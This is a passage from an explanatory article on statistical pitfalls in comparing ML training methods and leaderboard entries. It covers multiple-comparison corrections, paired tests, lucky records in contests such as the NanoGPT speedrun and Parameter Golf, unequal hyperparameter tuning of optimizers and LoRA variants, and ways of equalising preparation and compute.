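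Unequal tuning causes the same difficulty. If A's teams tried 50 settings each and B's tried five, the extra tuning would really improve A's entries, and the improvement would hold on any new test. A score corrected for luck would still include all of that improvement, so readers couldn't tell how much of A's score came from the method and how much from the extra tuning.

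## Decide which differences are real

At the 5% level, a useless variant of a training method will test as better than the baseline 5% of the time. That may be tolerable for one variant, but if a team tries 20 useless variants and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false winner is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

In practice the variants usually share the same baseline runs, so the tests are not independent. If the baseline's average is as noisy as each variant's, the chance of at least one false winner falls to about 34%. The expected number of false winners among 20 useless variants is still one, because several can win at once when the baseline scores low by chance.

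Statisticians control these errors in two ways:

- The **family-wise error rate** is the chance of at least one false positive among all the comparisons made.
- The **false discovery rate** is the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive (zero if there are none).

Suppose a team tests 100 variants, of which 10 are really better. Each test detects a real improvement 80% of the time and
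 has a 5% false positive rate. Without correcting for multiple comparisons, the team should expect 8 real winners and 4.5 false ones, so about a third of its discoveries would be wrong.

### Three corrections, one list

A team has compared six variants with a baseline and sorted the p-values. Five are below 0.05. Each correction replaces that limit with stricter ones:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
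|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| **Winners** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of six comparisons is tested at about 0.83%. The six false-positive chances add up to 5%, so the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive, can't exceed 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on each other.

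Holm starts with the smallest p-value and sets each limit at 5% divided by the number of variants still on the list, first six, then five, and so on. Here it stops at 0.027, the first p-value above its limit. This is safe because the limit is strict enough when the first useless variant is tested. If four variants are useless, for example, at most two real winners can come off the list before the first useless one, so the limit for that one is 5%/4 or less. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer winners.

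Benjamini-Hochberg multiplies the Bonferroni limit by each p-value's position in the list. It finds the *last* p-value within its limit, here 0.031, and accepts everything up to that point. The third variant therefore counts as a winner although its p-value of 0.027 is above its own limit. The procedure keeps the false discovery rate at 5% or less if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence.

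Holm suits a claim that a particular method beats the baseline, where one false positive would make the claim wrong. If a team is choosing which variants to study further, Benjamini-Hochberg is a better fit, since a false positive only leads to some extra runs. For either correction, the number of comparisons must include unpublished ones.

The same problem affects confidence intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares ways of widening them so that they all hold at once when evaluating 3 to 20 models or prompts. A bootstrap that adjusts for the dependence between comparisons gave slightly narrower intervals, but it was less reliable and failed on right-or-wrong data where one outcome dominated. Bonferroni's cruder intervals are the safer default there.

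### Compare entries item by item

The p-values have to come from a test of the gap between two entries' scores. When both entries are scored on the same items, the uncertainty in that gap depends on how often they disagree. Separate error bars don't show this, because each describes the uncertainty in only one score. The common shortcut of treating two entries as tied when their error bars overlap can therefore mislead.

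Suppose system X solves 360 of 500 problems (72%) and system Y solves 340 (68%). Their 95% intervals run from about 68% to 76% and from 64% to 72%, so they overlap slightly. If X alone solves *b* problems and Y alone solves *c*, the standard error of the gap is:

SE of gap = √( [ (*b* + *c*)/*n* − gap² ] / *n* )

The same two scores can lead to opposite conclusions:

| | Similar systems | Unrelated systems |
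|---|---|---|
| Problems only X solves | 30 | 115 |
| Problems only Y solves | 10 | 95 |
| Gap | 4 points | 4 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.25 points | 2.9 points |
| p-value | 0.002 | 0.17 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which ignores the problems on which the systems agree and computes how likely a fair coin would be to split the rest at least this unevenly. A fair coin would rarely produce a split of 30 to 10 but could easily produce one of 115 to 95, although the gap is 20 problems in both.

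Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied paired tests to two public leaderboards of language models. To detect a gap with 80% probability at the 5% level, a test needs about this many items:

items needed = ( 2.8 × standard deviation of the item-by-item differences / gap )²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection (the test's power). In the example, this gives about 380 items for the similar systems and 2,050 for the unrelated ones. Across 40 pairs from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the paired calculation typically needed fewer than half as many items as the usual formula for separate samples.

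Even so, 11 of the 40 pairs were compared on too few items to reliably detect a gap of the displayed size. The same was true of four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, and of six of the nine when the analysis allowed for correlation between questions on the same subject. On one benchmark with 10,042 items, two models were 0.46 points apart. An approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 and an exact test gave 0.054. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take about twice as many items, so it makes little sense to argue over whether the p-value is above or below 5%.

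Correcting for many comparisons increases the number of items needed. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction over all 40 pairs requires about 2.1 times as many. The Holm correction requires no more than that.

Item-by-item tests also can't show whether the result would survive retraining both models with new seeds.

### Which entries could be the best?

A reader who only wants to know whether the leader is really the best doesn't need a verdict on every pair. Multiple Comparisons with the Best is a family of methods for that question. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

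1. Calculate the gap between every two entries on the shared items.
2. Resample the items many times to find a margin that the chance errors in all these gaps stay within 95% of the time.
3. Remove every entry that trails any other by more than the margin.

The entries that remain are the plausible winners. The procedure can remove the truly best entry only if luck shifts some gap by more than the margin, which happens at most 5% of the time. If only one entry remains, there is good evidence that it is the best. If 20 remain, the data can't rule out any of them, though they may still differ in quality and in how likely they are to be the best.

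*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, applies a version of this to simulated results resembling those on a later edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Across resampled prompts, the reported winner was the truly best model 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the data. The set of plausible winners included the best model at least 95% of the time, as intended, but it contained 8 to 35 models.

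The low success rates are a poor measure of how much a user loses by choosing the reported winner. Among 100 models within a tenth of a point of each other, the top-ranked model would rarely be the best, but the difference would hardly matter. The size of the sets of plausible winners is more useful for comparing training methods. If a set includes entries from both methods, the leaderboard hasn't shown which method produced the best entry.

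In the made-up leaderboard of methods A and B, where each entry has independent test luck of 2 points, the margin for 110 entries would be roughly 12 points. About 90% of the entries would remain in the set, including nearly all of B's.

### Records set by luck

Leaderboards also produce a history of records, which people read as a history of progress. Suppose 100 equally good entries arrive in random order and their scores differ only by luck. The first is automatically a record. The second beats it with probability 1/2, the third is the best of three with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of records is therefore a harmonic sum:

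1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

| Equally good entries | Expected records |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 |

If all entries are equally good, early ones often set records by chance, but the hundredth has only a 1% chance of doing so. A long series of records is therefore good evidence that entries are improving. If SWE-bench Verified's 173 entries had all been equally good, we would expect about six records over its whole history, but it had 13 in 2025 alone. This supports the overall trend but doesn't show that each record was a real improvement.

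A lucky record also makes the next real improvement harder to recognize. In Møllersen and Holsbø's simulation of 1,000 equally good classifiers, a new classifier that is truly 1.05 points better has only a 2% chance of matching a record at the upper end of its 95% range.

Repeatedly checking one evaluation while it runs creates a similar problem. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated evaluations of six equally good models and checked the results 200 times during each run. Methods designed for a single check at the 5% level produced at least one false statement about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs. Someone who stops the evaluation as soon as the leader seems clear will often stop on a false result.

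Their remedy treats evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes a fixed fraction of it on every item, betting that X will outscore Y. If X is no better than Y, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the gambler *ever* reaches 20 units is at most 5%. So we can check the gambler's total after every item and stop whenever we like.

With a stake of 25%, each problem that only X solves multiplies the winnings by 1.25, and each that only Y solves multiplies them by 0.75. For the similar systems above, the winnings are 1.25^30 × 0.75^10, or about 45 units, which exceeds the required 20, so X wins. Khosravi and Huo average the winnings over five stakes, from 3% to 50%, which here gives 49. To cover all 30 ordered pairs among six models, the simplest correction raises the requirement from 20 units to 600, and X's lead would no longer be enough.

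### How two contests decide what counts as a record

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed validation set (loss measures how badly a model predicts text). As of February 2025, the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) required a new record to have enough training runs to show at p < 0.01 that its average loss was 3.28 or less.

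A fixed target is sensible because a lucky record doesn't raise the standard for later entries. Errors don't accumulate either, since anyone who builds on a false record has to pass the test with their own runs.

But the 1% applies to each attempt. A recipe whose true average is exactly on the borderline would pass 1% of the time, so after 69 independent attempts there is an even chance that at least one has passed by luck. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that the history shows only ideas that worked. By its count, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, reducing the time from 45 minutes to 1.43. Luck could explain some of the small steps, but not a 31-fold speedup.

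One such step came in May 2026, when three students reduced the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports that this improvement followed dozens of failed experiments. Ten runs gave a p-value of about 0.0014, which would remain significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction for up to 35 attempts. No correction is necessary if the team chose the recipe first and then made ten fresh runs, but if some of those runs helped it choose, dozens of attempts put the result close to the 35-attempt limit.

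The speedrun also has a track that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents made about 10,000 runs on this track in two weeks and reduced the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. If every run had been a separate test of a useless change at the 1% level, about 100 would have passed by chance. The track requires results to clear a noise threshold, and the agents repeated promising settings with many seeds, using 31 in one case.

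A valid record doesn't show that every part of the recipe helps. When one agent removed components one at a time and readjusted some settings, its record improved by about 20 steps because some of the components had been hurting performance.

Parameter Golf, a contest run by OpenAI in spring 2026, shows how hard it is to keep to a strict rule. Contestants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train a model, and the model and its code together had to fit in 16 megabytes. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people in eight weeks. Many were small changes to the leading entries.

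According to *record submissions*, a guide to the contest, a new record had to lower the loss by at least 0.005 nats (a unit of loss) with p < 0.01. The minimum gain helps rule out lucky results because, judging by the spread among six runs of one leading entry, a variant that is only as good as the leader would beat it by that much in about 0.1% of cases when run three times.

The organizers applied a much looser standard in their April review. *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard with BOS fix* (cocohearts, 2026), a maintainer's change to the leaderboard, uses a cutoff of p < 0.25. The new top entry initially missed that cutoff, with a p-value of 0.325 according to another contestant's notes. Its author then added three runs from an independent reproduction and calculated 0.127, and the maintainer admitted the entry with a final p-value of 0.188. The author put the gain at about 0.0015 nats,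 less than a third of the written minimum.

The improvement may well be real. The three reproduced runs were slightly better than the submitted ones, and on their own they give a p-value of about 0.09. But with a cutoff of 0.25, ten useless changes, tested independently, would have a 94% chance of producing at least one false record.

OpenAI also says that it independently reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard. Reproduction protects against lucky results better than a stricter p-value does, provided the entry is judged on the new runs alone. If the new runs are pooled with the submitted ones, as in the April case, the combined result still includes any luck that helped the entry get noticed.

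The last record led to a dispute about selection. Its author had submitted six variants minutes before the deadline, finished testing them afterward and withdrew five. In the discussion under *Update leaderboard with May 1 audited rows* (cocohearts, 2026), a rival called this picking the winner of a parallel search after the fact. The author replied that the six variants combined two known improvements with two existing models, and that three had failed because others couldn't reproduce the underlying model and two because the change made results worse. The maintainers kept the record.

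The rival was right that this is selection by outcome, however good the reasons for trying each variant. But correcting for six attempts is easy, and under the written rule the winner would need p < 0.0017 instead of p < 0.01.

### How many seeds it takes

Strict rules are unpopular because they require many training runs. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation σ, detecting a true gain δ at the 5% level with 80% power requires about this many runs of each method:

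runs per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

When σ and δ are both 1 point, this gives 16 seeds per method. A team that compares 19 methods with a baseline has to replace 5% with 5%/19, which raises the 1.96 to 3.01 and the number of seeds per method to 30. A study described later is about this size, with 20 variants of the post-training method DPO.

| True gain, with σ = 1 point | Seeds per method, one comparison | Seeds per method, 19 comparisons |
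|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 | 8 |
| 1 point | 16 | 30 |
| 0.5 points | 63 | 119 |

These figures assume that σ is known. Estimating it from the data requires a few more runs. With only three seeds per method, a team has less than a one in four chance of detecting a 1-point gain, even without a correction. With 16 runs per method, correcting for 19 comparisons lowers its chance of detecting a given 1-point gain from 80% to 43%. A non-significant result from such an experiment is therefore poor evidence that a method doesn't work.

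Running each of 20 methods 30 times takes 600 runs, but a team can get the same statistical power with fewer. All 19 comparisons use the baseline, so extra baseline runs improve every one of them. With 80 runs of the baseline and 19 of each other method, the team needs only 441 runs.

A team can save more runs by screening all the methods with a few seeds each and retesting only the most promising on fresh seeds. If it retests three and bases its claims only on the new runs, it has to correct for three comparisons, which takes 21 seeds per method, or 84 runs including the baseline. The screening may drop a method that really is better.

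## Give each method the same tuning effort

A difference between two methods can persist across any number of new seeds and still come from unequal tuning. Suppose a method's scores across a range of hyperparameter settings average 70 with a standard deviation of 3, all of it due to real differences between the settings. The best of 50 random settings would score 76.7 on average, while a single random setting would average 70. If we call the tuned copy the "new method" and the untuned copy the "baseline", the new method wins by almost 7 points, and retraining both with new seeds would confirm the win. But both are the same method, so the experiment has only compared how much each copy was tuned.

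### Plot the best score against the number of trials

Tuning trials form a population, as leaderboard entries do, so the formula for the expected best of *k* entries also applies to them. Suppose a team tries five random settings of each of two methods. Method X scores 60, 62, 64, 66 and 80, and method Y scores 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74.

| Trials allowed | Expected best, X | Expected best, Y | Ahead |
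|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4 | 72.0 | Y |
| 2 | 70.8 | 73.0 | Y |
| 3 | 74.2 | 73.5 | X |
| 4 | 77.2 | 73.8 | X |
| 5 | 80.0 | 74.0 | X |

Y is the better choice for someone who can run only two trials, and X is better with three, so we can't say which method is better without stating a tuning budget. Readers of a leaderboard wouldn't see this, because it would show only the last row.

X's advantage depends entirely on one trial. Finding one very good setting in five trials is compatible with a true rate of such settings anywhere from 0.5% to 72% (a 95% interval), so the point where the curves cross is uncertain. The team should also retrain that setting with new seeds to check that the result of 80 wasn't luck.

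*Show Your Work*, by Dodge and colleagues, proposed reporting such curves. They need no extra training because they use validation scores that a team already has from its search. The paper's formula draws the *k* trials with replacement. For X and Y, it gives lower figures than the table does, and X leads only from four trials onward (74.0 to 73.4 at four). *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, by Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), proved that this estimator is biased and tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased alternative. Drawing without replacement, as in the table, avoids the bias.

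Either calculation requires independent trials, such as those from a random search. If people choose each setting after seeing the earlier results, the later trials tend to be better, and a random draw from all of them doesn't show what a shorter search would have found.

The best method can change more than once as the tuning budget grows. Dodge and colleagues compared three ways of feeding words to a sentiment classifier: fixed word vectors, the pretrained language model ELMo with its weights frozen, and ELMo with its weights trained further. The fixed vectors were best for budgets under two hours, frozen ELMo for about six hours to a day, and further-trained ELMo for around ten days. An earlier paper had recommended frozen ELMo, but that recommendation held only for the middle range of budgets.

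The curve can also give a rough estimate of how much tuning went into a published result. The SciTail paper, which introduced a test of whether one sentence follows from another, reported that its new model beat three others. When Dodge and colleagues tuned these models by random search, a simple word-overlap baseline needed about 2 trials to match its published score, while the new model needed about 20. With more trials, every model improved well beyond its published score, and which model led depended on the number of trials. These estimates depend on the search ranges that Dodge and colleagues chose, since the SciTail paper didn't report any.

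Such omissions were normal at the time. Of 50 papers sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the search ranges.

A comparison with unequal tuning budgets is still informative if the method with the smaller budget wins, because giving that method more trials wouldn't reverse the result. If the other method wins, the cause could be the method itself, its larger budget or both.

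### When the baseline gets tuned too

Researchers have repeatedly found that published gains shrink or vanish under equal tuning. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Melis and colleagues (2018) traced two published improvements on the LSTM, then a standard network for modelling text, to more careful tuning. When the models were tuned fairly, the plain LSTM performed best. Lucic and colleagues (2018) found no clear winner among competing GANs, which learn to generate images by trying to fool a second network. Musgrave and colleagues (2020) found that much of the claimed progress disappeared in metric learning, which trains models to place similar items close together.

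The same thing has happened more recently with optimizers, the rules that decide how each training step changes a model's weights. The usual choice for language models is AdamW, which gives every weight its own step size. Many papers have proposed faster alternatives, often claiming to reach the same loss with half the training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that several of these papers had run AdamW at a learning rate inherited from the training recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 model. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters (weights). An optimizer reported to be twice as fast as untuned AdamW could therefore be no faster than tuned AdamW.

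Wen and colleagues then tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, with the same procedure:

1. Start from settings close to those in the paper that proposed the optimizer.
2. Vary one hyperparameter over a grid of values while holding the others fixed.
3. Keep a new value if it lowers the validation loss by more than 0.003.
4. Go through all the hyperparameters again until no change helps.

They did this in six combinations of model size and amount of data, and retuned only the most sensitive hyperparameters in six more. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, where full searches take a lot of compute, they mostly predicted the best settings from those of the smaller models. In the one case they checked with a full search, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

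To measure speed, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of training text and calculated:

speed-up = text AdamW needs to reach a given loss / text the other optimizer needs

No optimizer exceeded a speedup of 1.4. The fastest, including Muon and Soap, adjust whole matrices of weights together instead of adjusting each weight separately. At 1.2 billion parameters, their speedup fell to about 1.1 and no longer improved results on other benchmarks. With the most training data, the AdamW model averaged 67.2% on ten benchmarks and the Muon model averaged 67.0%.

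The original Soap paper, by contrast, tuned its AdamW baseline separately. Its claimed speed-up of 1.4 was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured, which supports their explanation that weak baselines caused most of the inflated claims.

Equal tuning doesn't always make careful studies agree. Semenov and colleagues (2025) found that two relatives of AdamW, AdEMaMix and Mars, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement with their own results to batch size, the amount of text in each training step. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with at most 100,000 tokens per step, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches make each step noisier, which suits optimizers that average out noise. In larger experiments with more similar batches, the teams used different learning rates, and Wen and colleagues also tuned Muon's learning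 rate separately for different parts of the network. Both rankings could be right for the conditions each team used.

### Tuned for what?

A fair search must also optimize the right measure. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared Muon and AdamW in nearly 600 pretraining runs, and Muon consistently reached a lower loss. But people rarely use a model straight after pretraining, so the study also included 29,000 fine-tuning runs, in which a pretrained model learns a narrower task.

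They measured how well each model learned the new task and how much of its earlier training it forgot. With little pretraining data, the Muon models had the better combination of the two, but with enough data the AdamW models overtook them. When the new task was mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models (30 million parameters) and at 10 for the largest (600 million).

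Li and colleagues also retuned the pretraining settings for the best results after fine-tuning instead of the lowest pretraining loss. The reversal remained, so tuning for the wrong target doesn't fully explain it. For small models with plenty of data, Muon therefore gives lower pretraining loss, but AdamW gives better results after fine-tuning.

Neither study tested models above 1.2 billion parameters, so it's still unclear which optimizer is better for the largest models. A formula that Wen and colleagues fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but this is a long extrapolation. Kimi K2, a much larger language model, was trained with a variant of Muon.

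### Identical settings can pick the winner

The common shortcut of giving every method the same settings favours whichever method those settings suit, even though it looks fair. One such setting is weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW works best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while Lion, a similar optimizer, needs about 0.6, so using either value for both would handicap one of them.

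LoRA, a way to fine-tune language models with fewer computing resources, provides the clearest example. It freezes the model's weights and, for each selected layer, trains two small matrices whose product is added to that layer's weights. Researchers have proposed dozens of variants and often claim large gains. Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers on these variants and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate. Only one tuned the learning rate, the batch size and the size of the added matrices together.

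They then compared LoRA with several variants over a wide grid of learning rates. PiSSA, for example, starts the added matrices from the most important components of the original weights instead of from random numbers and zeros. These are the average accuracies on two mathematics tests for Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, with three training runs for each figure:

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
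|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |
| Each method's best | 20.5% | 20.7% |

PiSSA beats LoRA by 4.6 points if both use the lowest of these learning rates, but LoRA wins by 4.3 points if both use the highest. When each method uses its best rate, PiSSA leads by 0.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.6 estimated from the spread between runs.

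The best learning rates differ because the loss curves more sharply around some methods' starting weights than others. A large step overshoots where the loss curves sharply, so the best learning rate tends to be inversely proportional to the curvature. On another small model, Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues measured about ten times as much curvature at PiSSA's starting point as at LoRA's, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about ten times lower, so any shared learning rate would be wrong for at least one of them.

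Once tuned, LoRA and all nine variants scored within 0.84 points of each other on Qwen3-0.6B. The gaps were at most about 2 points on models with up to 13 billion parameters, where the researchers tested only four variants. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, in more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants, that plain LoRA matched or beat most of them when properly tuned.

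Equal tuning removes false gains but should leave real ones, so some variants may still be better. Lee and colleagues mention LoRA-One, which reported a gain of about 2% after tuning the learning rates thoroughly.

Shared settings are less of a problem when they favour the baseline. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) tests two modifications of Muon using settings tuned for Muon itself. In one set of experiments, the modified versions beat Muon at all three model sizes, and separate tuning could only have helped them. In a second set, two rival modifications, AdaMuon and NorMuon, also used Muon's settings. Those settings may suit some modifications better than others, so the wins over these rivals are weaker evidence than the wins over Muon.

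### Why equal trial counts are not equal effort

Giving methods the same number of trials is better than giving them the same settings, but the result also depends on the range of values searched. Suppose a method works well only if its learning rate falls within a band whose upper end is three times its lower end. One team knows roughly where the band is and searches a tenfold range around it. Another team is new to the method and searches a millionfold range. Both pick values at random on a logarithmic scale.

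| | Tenfold range | Millionfold range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one trial falls in the band | 48% | 8% |
| Chance that at least one of five does | 96% | 34% |

The second team would need about 39 trials to match the first team's five. If two hyperparameters each had such a band, the chance of getting both right in one trial would be 23% for the first team and 0.6% for the second.

The LoRA experiment has the same problem. If we pick one of its 12 learning rates at random, PiSSA's expected score is 14.1% and LoRA's is 12.3%. If we try three and keep the best, the expected scores are 19.1% and 18.1%, and if we try all 12, the gap almost disappears. PiSSA's advantage with little tuning also depends on which rates we search. With a single trial from the four rates between 0.000063 and 0.00036, PiSSA's expected score is 19.7% and LoRA's is 16.5%. With the four from 0.0002 to 0.0011, LoRA is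 slightly ahead, by 19.4% to 19.0%.

In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020) argue that an optimizer isn't fully specified without its search range. They define an optimizer as an update rule plus a probability distribution for drawing its hyperparameters. People who propose an optimizer would then have to publish both, and others could test the two together with random search.

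Existing optimizers had no such distributions, so the researchers estimated them. They ran each optimizer with widely varying settings on a set of tasks, kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result, and fitted a distribution to those settings. They used the same distributions on all nine tasks in the comparison, which included recognizing images, predicting text and classifying film reviews.

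The main comparison was between Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, and SGD, an older method that uses the same step size for all weights. At every budget, tuning only Adam's learning rate was the most likely to give the best result on a randomly chosen task. The SGD variants were about 20% behind it at small budgets and 10% behind at large ones. Tuning all four of Adam's hyperparameters was worse than tuning only the learning rate at small budgets, because there were more settings to get wrong, but came within 2 to 3% of it with more trials.

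An influential 2017 study by Wilson and colleagues found SGD as easy to tune as Adam. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own results to the 2017 study's search ranges, which were chosen by hand for each problem. If whoever chooses the ranges already knows where the good settings are, the search doesn't measure how hard those settings are to find.

Their own procedure also depends on human choices, although they describe it as almost entirely free of them. They chose the 20% cutoff and the shapes of the distributions, and the tasks they used to estimate the distributions overlap with those in the final comparison. The distributions therefore already contained some information about the test problems, and the computation used to get it doesn't count toward the optimizers' tuning budgets. This treats the optimizers alike, but a user with a very different problem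 may find all of them harder to tune. The networks were also small by today's standards, so the result is better evidence for the procedure than for using Adam today.

Knowledge from past use can help or hurt an older method. Years of experience let people search a narrower range of settings, an advantage that trial counts leave out. But people also copy default settings without checking them, as happened with AdamW's learning rate. Trials can also take different amounts of time. In Dodge and colleagues' comparison of a neural network with logistic regression, one trial took 39 seconds for the network and 1.6 seconds for logistic regression.

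Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule can make such comparisons completely fair, and instead ask authors to report what they did. For a claim about a training method, I want at least the search range for each hyperparameter and how the authors chose it, the number of trials, and every trial's score. With those, a reader can draw the curves and see whether the winner depends on the budget or the range.

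### Equal preparation for the test

Models can also differ in how well their training prepared them for a particular benchmark. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call such preparation "training on the test task". For example, a developer might add multiple-choice questions to the training data or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores. The term doesn't cover training on the test questions themselves, which would be cheating.

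One study compared 56 language models on MMLU and GSM8K, tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. For the same amount of pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant.

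Two further experiments support the explanation that the newer models had simply had more practice. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned some of the older models on the task data, which produced a gap much like the original one. Fine-tuning all the models removed it. In the second, they took two benchmarks on which newer models had shown no advantage and rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models then scored higher than the older ones, which suggests that they were better at the format rather than that they had memorized the answers.

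The remedy is to fine-tune all models the same way before testing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this for 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, tried three learning rates and kept the version that scored best on validation data. On average, this raised the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in the same order from about 76% to about 88%. (The paper reports these as rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.76, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings.) Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

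More agreement doesn't prove that the new rankings are more accurate. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and part of the agreement is probably because larger models do better at almost everything. The researchers also excluded six benchmarks where fine-tuning behaved oddly, such as by failing to help more than a fifth of the models.

The remedy has its own tuning problem. All 61 models were fine-tuned at the same three learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.00005, using a method that, like LoRA, trains only a small number of weights. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-3-1B, LoRA worked best at rates between 0.0002 and 0.0011, depending on the batch size. The two studies differ in tasks and other settings, so this doesn't show that the 61 models were undertrained. But if the best rate for some of them was outside the range, the models weren't equally prepared.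 Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete adaptation may explain some of the remaining disagreement between benchmarks.

Many benchmarks have no training data, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a version that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training set. This version made the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks more consistent. It was also more stable than ordinary fine-tuning on a reasoning benchmark, where the result can depend on the choice of training data.

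Equal preparation could also change what developers work on. *Leaderboard Incentives*, an ICML 2026 paper, models a benchmark as a game between developers who choose how much to train for it. Under current rules, the game has no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing strategy. If the organizers tune every model before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one stable outcome, in which the models rank by their underlying quality.

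This kind of ranking is useful to someone who plans to fine-tune a model, but less so to someone who will use it as it is. It can also hide the effect of a training method. If a post-training method improves a model's mathematics, fine-tuning both that model and the baseline on mathematics problems may erase the difference, even though the method worked as intended. Comparing the models before and after fine-tuning shows whether the method's advantage lasts or whether the baseline can match it after fine-tuning on the task.

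## Hold computing cost equal

Giving two methods the same number of tuning trials isn't fair if one method's trials take ten times as long. We can give them the same amount of computing instead, but there are several ways to measure it, and the choice of measure can change which method ranks first.

Suppose methods P and Q each train a language model until it scores 70% on a test, using the same machine and the same amount of data per step. Q needs 30% fewer steps, but each step takes 20% more arithmetic and 60% more time, because the extra arithmetic uses the processors inefficiently. Finding good settings takes 20 runs for P and five for Q. Q's model also writes longer answers, so it takes more computation to use.

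| What we count | Method P | Method Q | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 100,000 | 70,000 | Q |
| Training data (tokens) | 10 billion | 7 billion | Q |
| Arithmetic operations (P = 100) | 100 | 84 | Q |
| Wall-clock time of one run | 10 hours | 11.2 hours | P |
| Money for one run, at $20 an hour | $200 | $224 | P |
| Machine time for all the tuning runs | 200 hours | 56 hours | Q |
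| Machine time per million answers afterward | 50 hours | 80 hours | P |

If we add the last two rows together, Q is cheaper for up to 4.8 million answers and P is cheaper beyond that.

Different decisions call for different measures:

- Training steps help researchers understand how an optimizer works, but they matter little to users, because a step can take any amount of time.
- Data is the right measure when examples are scarce, as with text in a small language or ratings by experts.
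- Arithmetic operations allow comparisons between teams with different hardware, but they leave out the time that processors spend waiting.
- Wall-clock time matters to a team with a given machine and a deadline.
- Money matters to a team that rents its machines, since using twice as many processors may finish a run sooner but at a higher price.
- Total cost, including tuning, suits a new problem for which nobody knows good settings.
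- The cost of running the model matters most for a product with many users.

*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW with Muon, Soap and two related optimizers in more than 250 training runs. Its data factor measures how much each optimizer gets out of its training data relative to AdamW, so a factor of 2 means that each token counts as much as two do with AdamW. Its time factor is the same measure for wall-clock time.

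| Optimizer | Data factor | Time factor |
|---|---|---|
| Soap | 2.57 | 1.44 |
| Muon | 2.08 | 1.01 |
| Scion | 1.99 | 1.26 |
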